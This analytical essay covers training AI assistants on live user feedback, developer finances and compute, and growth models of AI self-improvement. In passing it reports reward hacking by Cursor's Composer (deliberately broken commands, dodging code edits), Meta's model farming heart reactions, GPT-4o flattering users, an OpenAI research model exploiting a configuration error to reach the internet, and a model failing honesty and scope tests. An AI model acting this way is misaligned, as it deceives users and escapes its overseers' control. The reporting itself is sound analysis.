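Meta's V12 is the clearest published case. On user prompts, the reward model preferred V12's replies to the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for most successful releases. But in the A/B test, engagement depth fell 2.9% and breadth rose only 0.05%. An earlier warning was that the reward model preferred V12 only 43.7% of the time on prompts from Meta's internal testers. V12 had also begun to use many more emojis. Meta now aims for a preference rate of about 60% and treats anything over 65% as a sign of trouble.

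This limits how much a company can gain from one cycle, however much compute it has. Once training has used up the useful signal in the reward model, more training makes the assistant worse, and the company has to collect new conversations and ratings before it can improve the assistant further. The 65% threshold is based mainly on one failed release, so the exact number may not hold for other products.

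Composer learned two ways to avoid penalties during training. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool commands, such as a broken command to read a file. The model began to issue broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, because those attempts never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures. Part of Composer's reward also depended on the quality of its edits, so it could avoid a penalty for bad code by asking a question instead of writing any code. The share of replies with edits fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward.

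When Meta put too much weight on heart reactions from users, its model learned a crude way to get them, which was to keep ending conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Its scores for helpfulness and safety also fell.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such tricks easier to catch than simulated training does. In a simulation, cheating only raises the score, whereas real users complain when their work doesn't get done. The two Composer cases fit this argument fairly well, though Cursor caught at least the second by monitoring how often the model edited code. The argument also holds only if the reward reflects what users want and users notice when something is wrong.

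OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Many users liked the updated model, at least at first, but it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been holding this behaviour back, but it didn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

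The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the positive results. It completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between replies, and how much people use the product. The new reward also used the thumbs ratings. A model that wins approval by flattery will do well in both training and testing, so the A/B test was a weak check for flattery. Meta's test of its characters was more independent, since their main reward came from annotators while the A/B tests measured users' activity.

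### When a better model gets a worse result

A/B tests can also mislead because people change what they ask for. In *When Both Sides Adapt*, Li (2026) describes two models that write emails. Each gets routine requests from 100 users, and 90% of its replies are usable. The old model's usable replies are mostly generic, while the new model's are mostly excellent. Users who get an excellent reply trust the model with a difficult email next, those who get a generic one make another routine request, and the rest leave.

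In the second round, the old model therefore gets 80 routine requests and 10 difficult ones, and the new model gets 10 routine and 80 difficult. Both succeed on 90% of routine requests. On difficult ones, the old model succeeds 30% of the time and the new model 70%. The new model loses the A/B test, with an overall success rate of 72.2% against the old model's 83.3%, even though it is at least as good on both kinds of request.

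Li separates the difference in success rates into two parts. On the old model's requests, the new model would have succeeded 87.8% of the time, 4.4 percentage points more than the old model. But the new model received harder requests, which lowered its success rate by 15.6 points and left it 11.1 points behind after rounding.

Conversely, a model can raise its success rate by steering users towards easy tasks without getting better at any of them. A short test may also miss a real improvement, because users who learned not to try certain tasks with the old version need time to find out that the new one can do them. Li's example is hypothetical, and none of the live trials reports whether the mix of requests changed. Companies could check this by publishing results for each kind of task alongside the totals.

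### Satisfaction, engagement and capability

The live trials measured three different things. Hearts and thumbs-ups measure satisfaction with a reply. Breadth and depth measure engagement, or how much people use the product, which can rise because an assistant is useful, entertaining or slow to get to the point. Capability is what the model can do when given a task. Cursor's share of lasting edits comes closest to measuring useful work, though programmers may keep mediocre code.

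Engagement and capability can diverge, as they did in Meta's V7. Meta built V7 from Llama 3.1 70B, and it scored lower than that model on every benchmark that Nie and colleagues report. On a set of competition mathematics problems, V7 got 50.5%, compared with 68.0% for Llama and 76.6% for GPT-4o. On one coding test, it got 66.6%, compared with 86.0% for Llama. The drop from Llama was smaller on a broad test of knowledge, from 83.6% to 79.5%. Yet people who chatted with both V7 and GPT-4o preferred V7's replies 46.2% of the time, up from 37.4% for V3.

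V7 was the last version before the public launch, so conversations from the full product can't have caused the drop. The drop came from training the model to be good company, which was also the purpose of the later data. That training did make the model better at following a character's instructions, which matters in this product. The share of replies that broke those instructions fell from 26.6% in V2 to 5.8% in V8, largely because annotators marked and rewrote bad replies.

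Users can teach a model new skills if they know something it doesn't, as when a programmer runs the model's code and pastes in the error message. Jin and colleagues tested a similar case with simulated users, who pointed out which step of a mathematical solution looked wrong without correcting it. Llama's average score on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%, with gains in science and general knowledge. But the simulated users knew where the errors were because human graders had already marked them, while people who ask an assistant for help with mathematics often can't tell where the errors are.

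Cursor learns from its users more often than any other company described here, but its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) attributes the main gains in coding ability to further pretraining, mostly on code, and to reinforcement learning on simulated programming sessions. For the next version, Composer 2.5, Cursor credits more training, more complex simulated tasks and new learning methods. Usage affects this training indirectly, because Cursor matches the simulated tasks to what its users most often do.

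Jackson and colleagues point out that it is much easier to simulate a computer than the person who uses it. A simulation can check whether code runs, but live training shows whether users wanted that code, whether the model should have asked first, and how long users will wait. The published gains from live training are in how well models suit their users, not in general capability.

### Whether the gains shrink

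No company appears to have published a curve of improvement against the amount of user data. The closest evidence is the series of A/B tests on Meta's characters. Engagement depth rose 18.2% with V11, fell 2.9% with V12 and rose 11.2% with V14, while breadth rose 4.5%, 0.05% and 8.8% respectively. The gains did not steadily decline over the nine months, but eight noisy tests, some of which included new features, couldn't reveal a gradual decline. Engagement also grew over the whole period, though Nie and colleagues say the model updates account for only part of this growth.

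A Meta reward model trained on annotators' choices up to September 2024 agreed with 72.5% of the September choices it was tested on, but with only 57.2% of October's and 55.8% of November's. Guessing would get 50%. In live chats between annotators and the characters, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 50.3% within a month. Adding each new batch of data made the reward model accurate on that batch but hardly improved it on the older ones.

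Much of each new batch therefore went into keeping up with changes in the conversations. Some of those changes came from new versions of the chat model and some from the product and its users, but the figures don't show how much came from each. Either way, a company with years of old ratings may have less of an advantage than the size of its archive suggests.

Conversations with new users may improve an assistant more than further conversations with the same ones. Jin and colleagues compared training data from 1,268 people with the same amount of data from 10 people, and the data from the larger group gave better results. This implies that more data helps less once a company has a broad sample of users, but the experiment is far too small to show when popular assistants would reach that point.

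Adapting to one person's taste may need very little data. Kleine Buening and colleagues simulated a user who preferred short, casual, beginner-friendly replies. After 50 interactions, the retrained model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons, and after 200 it won over 95%. The win rate had to level off as it neared 100%, but there is also little more to learn about a preference like this.

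Further rounds of training can help when a task has more to discover. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026), Dong, Ye and colleagues at Microsoft tested a repeated loop on two text-based puzzle games whose rules the model had to work out. The model played, wrote notes on what it had learned, and used them in later games. The benefit of the notes levelled off as they grew longer. The researchers then trained the model to play as if it had the notes, and it started the next round from a higher level and improved again. They ran only a few rounds, and the games gave clear feedback on whether a move had worked, which people using an assistant often don't.

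## Company accounts of how usage pays for compute

Users also improve later models by paying for current ones. A developer spends part of its revenue on chips, and investors and lenders pay for many more when they see that revenue growing. The developer trains its next model on some of those chips, and a better model may bring in more customers. This would work even if the developer never trained on users' conversations.

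OpenAI's figures fit this account. ServerNews' *Мощность ИИ ЦОД OpenAI утроилась в 2025 году, достигнув 1,9 ГВт* reports that its annualised revenue was $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and $20 billion in 2025. The electrical capacity of its data centres grew almost exactly in proportion, so revenue stayed at about $10 billion a year per gigawatt. OpenAI says it expands capacity in line with demand, but the constant ratio doesn't show whether revenue paid for the chips or more chips let OpenAI serve more paying customers.

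### Revenue and the compute bill

Anthropic's accounts are the best evidence available, because it went public in November 2026 and US law makes it liable for false statements in its prospectus. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* gives revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier. Compute and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion, less than four times as much as a year earlier. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* adds third-quarter figures from an amended filing. Some of the quarterly figures below are calculated from totals and ratios in the two filings.

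| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 | −$1.7 billion |
| April–June | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 | +$1.0 billion |
| July–September | $17.0 billion | $9.8 billion | $1.73 | −$0.6 billion |

In early 2025 Anthropic earned $0.40 for every dollar it spent on compute. It orders most capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so its compute bill barely rose when demand surged. It had also ordered that capacity expecting much lower sales. Its plans in late 2025 assumed revenue of up to $15.2 billion for 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap*, but it earned $33.2 billion in nine months.

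That shortfall in capacity raised Anthropic's costs in the third quarter. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* reports that $5 billion of compute on short-term contracts was a main cause of the operating loss, because such contracts cost significantly more than long ones. Revenue growth also slowed, from about 2.5-fold in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* suggests that demand for Claude's coding tools may be close to saturated. Anthropic says it has always had more demand than compute, which would also limit revenue. Outsiders can't yet tell which explanation matters more.

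OpenAI hasn't published accounts, and its figures are less certain. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times, cites unnamed people who put the company's annualised revenue at $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier. Finance chief Sarah Friar gave a similar figure for September on the record. Reuters says in *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports* that it could not verify the November figure.

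Annualised revenue combines current subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent usage, so it isn't money the company has already earned. It is also easy to get wrong. Reports in September put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $70 billion. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* explains that investors took a figure of $40 billion from August and added the 70% growth OpenAI later mentioned to them, although OpenAI and Anthropic calculate the measure differently.

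OpenAI had revenue of about $10 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 amount. That averages $12.5 billion a quarter, more than its third-quarter revenue. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that compute spending is growing 3× a year at OpenAI and 4× at Anthropic.

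### How developers divide their chips

A developer needs chips to run experiments, train final models and serve those models to users and its own staff. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month.

According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic uses one pool of compute for every purpose and does not disclose how it divides that pool. Based on its accounts, serving paying customers took at most 27% of compute spending in the first half of 2026, down from 44% a year earlier, and free use of Claude took at most another 7%. At least 66% therefore went to training, research and internal use.

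OpenAI has around one billion users, according to Epoch AI, and serving them took about half of its compute in 2025. If experiments took most of the other half, as they did in 2024, final training runs used less than a quarter of the total. A large rise in revenue may therefore do little to increase the size of the next training run if the company spends it on chips for serving customers or testing ideas.

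Developers with fewer customers spend a larger share of their compute budget on research. Epoch AI finds that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, spent $142 million on research compute and $38 million on serving its models in the first three quarters of 2025. Z.ai, also Chinese, spent $183 million on research compute and $9 million on serving in the first half of the year. Both companies spent several times their revenue on research compute, so investors must have paid for most of it.

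These shares measure spending, not the number of computing operations. OpenAI says it trains on its fastest hardware and serves many users on cheaper equipment, so a dollar may buy a different amount of compute for training than for serving users.

Customers have replaced investors as the main source of money for Anthropic's research. In the first half of 2025, the company had about $0.14 billion of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, and it spent at least $1.2 billion on compute for research and internal use. In the first half of 2026, it had $13.9 billion left and spent at least $5.9 billion on that compute. Even after about $3 billion in partner fees and marketing, the remaining revenue more than covered the research compute.

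But customers also compete with researchers for chips. Anthropic can't quickly increase the capacity it ordered a year or more ago. If demand jumps, it can limit usage, take chips from research, or rent more at short notice and pay extra, as it did in the third quarter. Customer usage may therefore delay current experiments even as it helps pay for training later models.

A developer can also use revenue to rent chips that another developer already has. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. The deal gives Anthropic chips that SpaceXAI could have used for its own Grok models, without adding to the world's supply.

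### What a fixed capability costs

Chips can serve more customers if each task takes less compute, and prices suggest that this has happened quickly. Epoch AI has found that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance fell between 9× and 900× a year, depending on the level. Its later reply to Ord estimated 5× to 10×. The estimates differ partly because they cover different tests and periods, but "price" can also mean several things. If a customer repeats failed attempts and can recognise a success for free,

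cost per completed task = price per token × tokens per attempt / success rate

Suppose an old model charges $10 per million tokens, uses 200,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds half the time. Each attempt costs $2, so a completed task costs $4 on average. A new model charges half as much per token, $5 per million, but uses 400,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time. Each attempt still costs $2, so running the test costs the same as before, but a completed task now costs $2.50 on average, 38% less.

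Token prices can rise while results get cheaper. In Epoch AI's FrontierMath comparison, GPT-5.2 matched o4-mini with less than an eighth of the tokens and at about a third of the cost, so its average price per token was nearly three times as high.

OpenAI's figures for two models it released in November 2026 show a smaller difference between token prices and test costs. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 and $10. Sol scored nearly the same as Astra on a programming test. Its tokens cost a quarter as much as Astra's, but running it on the test cost about a fifth as much, so it must have used roughly 20% fewer tokens.

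Extrapolating from a cost decline over a short period can produce enormous yearly rates. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost, about eleven weeks after the older model's release. A threefold fall in cost every eleven weeks would compound to roughly 200× a year. One pair of models is too little evidence to expect that rate, and estimates near 900× deserve similar caution.

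Benchmark prices also leave out the cost of having people check the work. If checking a result costs $20, the saving in the earlier example cuts the total by 6%, from $24 to $22.50. The price of a completed task in a real job may therefore fall much more slowly than the price of a benchmark score. Anthropic claims more modest savings for its own updates. It says Claude Opus 5.5 costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5, and Fable 5.1 costs about 25% less than Fable 5 on typical workloads.

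Prices also include profit, so they are an imperfect guide to compute costs. Anthropic spent 88 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving its models in the first half of 2025 and 15 cents a year later. If the company had passed the whole drop on to customers, its prices would have fallen much further. Some of the drop may reflect a different mix of products, or a shortage of capacity that kept Anthropic from serving more people.

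Lower prices don't necessarily free up chips for research, because customers may respond by using more. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* reports that OpenAI told investors its price cuts on cheaper models had increased usage. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) applies the term Jevons paradox to this pattern, after William Stanley Jevons, an economist who argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's coal consumption. Usage has risen faster than unit costs have fallen, so total spending on compute keeps growing.

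Serving agents has also become more efficient. Epoch AI combined chip sales with its Inference Performance Index to estimate that capacity for this work grew 4.6× in a year, while rated compute grew 2.6×. A given amount of rated compute could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Even so, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

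### Whether the loop pays for itself

Customers have paid for most of what Anthropic has spent so far. The company had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026, according to the filing quoted in thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It still had nearly $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it had spent only about $9 billion more than it had taken in from customers.

Anthropic's growth has attracted far more capital than the company has needed so far. It priced its shares at $83 (Anthropic, 2026), above the $70–$78 range that Krudy (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*. The company sold 956 million new shares, worth $79.4 billion before fees, and existing owners sold the rest of the $81 billion offering.

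Most of Anthropic's planned spending on compute is still to come. The company has committed to spend $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure, under contracts that run as late as 2045. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals would cost about $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver the capacity. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $68 billion a year. If revenue kept growing 47% a quarter, it would pass $103 billion a year early in 2027, but at 10% a quarter this would take more than a year. Revenue also has to cover staff, marketing and all the other contracts.

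Anthropic's revenue is less secure than its commitments to pay for compute. Muppidi and Hirsch, in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*, report that five customers provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that many customers can reduce or cancel their spending at any time. Anthropic can cancel its SpaceXAI contract at 90 days' notice from early 2027, but it must pay most other suppliers whether or not it uses the chips.

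Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines how Anthropic could order so much compute. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, the company announced a plan to invest $50 billion in infrastructure. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt connected with that plan, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue surged. Lenders were therefore relying on expected revenue, and borrowing meant Anthropic could get the chips years sooner than if it had saved up for them.

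About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for Google's TPU chips. A company created for the purpose borrows the money, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money from the equipment, and Broadcom, which supplies the chips, covers most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders receive 5.75% interest on $24 billion of that guaranteed debt and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that Broadcom doesn't guarantee.

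The difference of 2.75 percentage points comes to $660 million a year on the $24 billion. Broadcom's guarantee explains only part of that difference, because the lenders it protects are also repaid first. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data-centre projects, where Google guarantees part of the rent.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. This seems right for a company growing as fast as Anthropic, but the guarantees come from companies that profit from selling it chips. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* notes that Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, sell it compute, resell Claude and compete with it. If demand for AI fell sharply, Google and Broadcom might have to pay on their guarantees just as their own AI sales declined.

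In June 2026 Epoch AI found that capital spending by the largest cloud companies (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) was on track to overtake their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter. Operating cash flow is the money a business brings in before it invests. Companies can spend more than that for years by borrowing, issuing shares or using savings, but not indefinitely. Much of the five companies' cash comes from advertising, shopping and ordinary software, so AI users are not paying for the whole expansion.

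OpenAI depends far more on outside money than Anthropic does. It lost more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter, and the Wall Street Journal reports that it has committed to spend about $750 billion on compute through the end of the decade. OpenAI says it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. That would cover about three years of losses at the third quarter's rate, but its compute bill is due to rise. It recently reduced the size and target valuation of its latest funding round.

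### Models that users had to wait for

Compute improves a public assistant only if the developer finishes a model and releases it. In 2026, security and safety problems interrupted both steps at OpenAI. Miranda (2026) reports in *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados* that the company stopped training its most advanced models for two weeks after finding security risks in the forthcoming Astra. Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* that the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra in phases on 3 September.

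OpenAI paused training again later that month, after an internal research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, the company resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models on 1 October, after blocking internet access during training.

OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, reports that the model failed tests of safety and alignment, including honesty. OpenAI, quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), said the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what work it had done. Some of the compute used for it may have helped GPT-6.2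 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November, but customers never got the model OpenAI had planned to sell them in October.

Users also don't get all of a released model's capabilities. OpenAI judged that both GPT-6.2 models had reached its "critical" risk level for cybersecurity, and tightened the filters that block dangerous requests. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports from the prospectus that Anthropic postponed training a powerful new model over security concerns.

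Delays can also slow the revenue that pays for later models. OpenAI's sales surged after GPT-6 Astra, then stalled in October and November. The Wall Street Journal's sources mostly blame a poor reception for GPT-6.2. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) repeats that explanation in its headline. But GPT-6.2 was on sale for only the last two weeks of that period, and the cancelled October release or competition from Claude Opus 5.5 could explain at least as much of the stall. GPT-6.2 also beat its predecessor on OpenAI's chosen tests, at a lower cost, but this didn't lift sales in its first two weeks.

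## Growth models of when gains compound

Revenue, chips, better methods and user feedback can all improve an assistant in the same year, and people often say that such gains compound. This can mean that independent improvements multiply one another, that a company reinvests its proceeds in more compute, or that better models speed up the research that produces their successors. The first process gives exponential growth at most, while the other two can in principle exceed it.

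### Three equations

For independent factors,

effective compute = spending × chip performance per dollar × quality of methods

When factors multiply, their logarithmic growth rates add. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) uses yearly factors of about 3.0× for spending, 1.36× for chips and 2.8× for methods. Together they give a total growth of 11.4× a year, or a doubling every 3.4 months. Growth in spending alone would double the total every 7.6 months. If each rate is constant, their sum is too, so the total grows exponentially and no faster.

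For reinvestment,

dK/dt = s × K^a

K is the company's compute and dK/dt is how fast it grows. The constant s depends on how much of its revenue the company spends on chips, and a is the percentage by which revenue rises when compute rises 1%. If a is 1, compute grows exponentially, like savings at a fixed interest rate. Growth is slower than exponential if a is below 1 and faster if a is above 1. OpenAI's steady revenue of about $10 billion per gigawatt is consistent with a value of 1, though its models and prices also changed over those years. A value above 1 couldn't last long, because the company would soon need more chips than the industry makes.

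For research that speeds itself up, Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from

dA/dt = k × A^p

where A measures how capable or efficient AI systems are. The exponent p makes an enormous difference. The table starts A at 1 and sets k to 1.

| Exponent p | A at time 1 | A at time 1.5 | A at time 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| 1 (exponential) | 2.7 | 4.5 | 6.7 |
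| 1.5 | 4 | 16 | 400 |

With p at 1.5, A becomes infinite at time 2. Ord expects some limit to stop the real process before then, so the infinity only marks the time by which the equation must fail. He also shows that A can grow faster than exponentially without ever becoming infinite, as when dA/dt = A × ln A.

Growth also depends on how long each generation of AI takes to build. If every generation takes six months, capability stays finite at every date, however large the improvements are. Capability can reach infinity in a finite time only if the time per generation shrinks towards zero. Training runs can currently take three months or more, so build time could limit growth early on.

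Economists often describe research with an equation from Charles Jones's work in 1995:

dA/dt = k × R^λ × A^(1−β)

R is research effort. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. If R is a fixed number of people, growth in A eventually slows. But if AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the systems' efficiency doubles the number the chips can run. R is then proportional to A, so the exponent on A becomes 1 + λ − β, and progress is faster than exponential if λ/β is above 1. Much of the difference between growth models is in what they use for R.

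### A model in which compute sets the pace

Whitfill and colleagues assume that the only research input is experimental compute, E. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(AC)

dA/dt = k × A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute and A is the quality of methods. F can be any smooth function at first. Below, g is the growth rate of a quantity, measured as the yearly change in its logarithm.

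Dividing the research equation by A gives g_A = k × E^λ / A^β. This rate is constant only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, which means that λ × g_E = β × g_A, or

g_A = (λ/β) × g_E

Progress slows if methods improve faster than this, because A^β outgrows E^λ, and speeds up if they improve more slowly. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that, at recent rates of compute growth, half of any such gap closes within months.

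Let γ be the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises 1%. Horizon growth is then

g_Y = γ × (g_C + g_A)

If training and experimental compute both grow at the same rate g, substituting for g_A gives

g_Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

The horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. In this model, that requires γ to have been constant, which makes F a power law. Whitfill and colleagues expect γ to stay constant. Horizon growth would then be proportional to compute growth, so halving compute growth would halve horizon growth.

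Suppose compute grows 5× a year and the horizon doubles every 7 months. If compute growth slows to 2.24× a year, which is half as fast on a logarithmic scale, the horizon doubles every 14 months. Over four years, a one-hour horizon would then grow to about 11 hours instead of 116.

### The evidence and the projected delays

To check whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models in each family were built with nearly the same methods but different amounts of compute. If γ is constant, the log of the horizon should rise linearly with the log of compute, with the same slope in both families. They estimated horizons from benchmark scores, except for the Llama models, which they tested on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

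A single slope, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark, fitted the 30 data points well, with an R² of 0.906. The largest models did somewhat worse than the line predicted. One possible reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which left the largest with too little text for its size. The researchers therefore replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss under the Chinchilla formula, which raised R² to 0.949. A curve with shrinking gains fitted better still, with an R² of 0.972.

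Whitfill and colleagues don't consider this decisive, and it tests only half of the model. Comparing AI models built with the same methods can show how the horizon responds to training compute, but not how experimental compute improves methods. That second link still comes from the economic theory.

The forecasts use OpenAI's spending plans as reported in September 2025, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In these forecasts, a model with a 50% chance of completing month-long tasks arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and one with an 80% chance arrives seven years later than the simple trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins. If the gains from compute shrink as in the curved fit, a one-week horizon at 50% reliability is delayed by seven years rather than two.

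Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that if OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6× a year, halving compute growth would reduce horizon growth by about 45% rather than 50%. With staff growth of 2.3× a year, a rate that *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites for OpenAI, the same formula gives a reduction of about 40%.

Adding AI researchers to the model could change the result completely, because their number and ability would rise with A. The model rules out any takeoff driven by software alone, so its forecasts can't count as evidence against one. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and present the forecasts as valid only until such a takeoff begins.

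### The faster trend since 2023

In METR's revised series, the time horizon has doubled every 131 days (4.3 months) since 2023, compared with every 196 days over 2019–2025 as a whole. A horizon that doubles every 131 days grows 6.9× a year, while one that doubles every 7 months grows 3.3×. In Whitfill and colleagues' data, OpenAI's research and development compute grew about as fast as its horizon. If that ratio stayed constant, compute would have to grow about 6.9× a year to sustain the 131-day doubling. If the 7-month doubling instead required compute growth of 5× a year, the industry's training trend, the 131-day doubling would require nearly 14×.

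Nothing public suggests such an acceleration. OpenAI's data-centre compute grew about 4× a year in 2024 and 2025, and growth in chip sales has slowed since 2023. Training runs in 2026 could have grown faster than outsiders know, but the horizon began growing faster before then. The ratio that the model treats as constant has therefore probably risen by about 60%.

Some of the change may come from errors in the older measurements. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a researcher at a leading developer, who plans on a doubling every four months, calls the pre-2024 figures flaky because it is hard to time people accurately on very short tasks. But growth in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which doesn't use these human times, also sped up in 2024, so timing errors are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

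Longer reasoning at inference is another candidate, since the formula Y = F(AC) leaves out inference compute. *Think Fast* (2026) reports that the horizon doubles every 373 days when models must answer without written reasoning, about half the pace of METR's agents, which can reason and use tools. The tasks cover more subjects than METR's, so the gap may partly reflect the choice of tasks. The gap still suggests that much of the recent growth depends on models using more compute while they work.

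Better training methods could also explain the shorter doubling time. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45. At that value, if compute grows 5× a year, a 7-month doubling implies that methods improve about 2.7× a year, and a 131-day doubling implies about 14×. The higher figure is above Anson Ho's guess of 10× a year but well within his range. The improvement could be a large one-time gain from reinforcement learning, spread over several releases, rather than a permanently faster rate.

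AI's own contribution to research is a weaker explanation for the acceleration, which was already under way in 2024. Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, and a well-known trial that year found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. AI assistance may matter for models built in 2026, but it can hardly have started the acceleration.

Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning therefore seem the most likely causes. If the gains from these methods run out, horizon growth may become proportional to compute growth again, and a forecast based on the 131-day doubling would overestimate progress. If the gains continue, the delays that Whitfill and colleagues project are too long. Slower compute growth would delay progress in either case, because it would leave less compute for both training and experiments.

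### When AI systems do the research

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates how strong the feedback from AI to AI research must be for progress to keep accelerating without more people or compute. Better methods make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more research improves methods. The strength of this loop is

return to research × research effort gained per ECI point × ECI points gained from better methods

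The return to research is the growth of methods divided by the growth of research inputs. The calculation assumes both triple every year, so the return is 1. Multiplying effective compute by 2.7, one unit on a natural-log scale, adds about 6.5 ECI points. The loop strength therefore exceeds 1 only if each extra point increases research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

The calculation tests whether AI has reached that threshold by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 ECI points higher. AI tools had no clear benefit for engineers when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, but Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

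At 9% per point, the loop strength is about 0.56. A 1% increase in research effort improves methods by 1%, the better models then add another 0.56%, and the next round adds 0.31%. The total approaches 2.3%, more than double the benefit without feedback, but without new inputs each round adds less than the last.

The threshold depends heavily on how fast methods improve. If methods improve 10× a year while research inputs triple, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7% per point, so the estimated 9% would be enough. But research inputs may have grown faster than the calculation assumes. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months. The fourfold productivity gain is also very likely an overestimate; METR's survey of technical workers found 1.4× to 2×. I think the loop is more likely below the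 threshold than above it, but the data aren't strong enough to settle the matter.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives two conditions for progress to accelerate on a fixed stock of chips. AI systems must be able to do a growing share of research tasks, and the amount of research each chip can support must grow quickly. If AI does only some tasks, the remaining tasks limit the pace of research. If AI can do more tasks but isn't more efficient, the same computing power is spread over more work.

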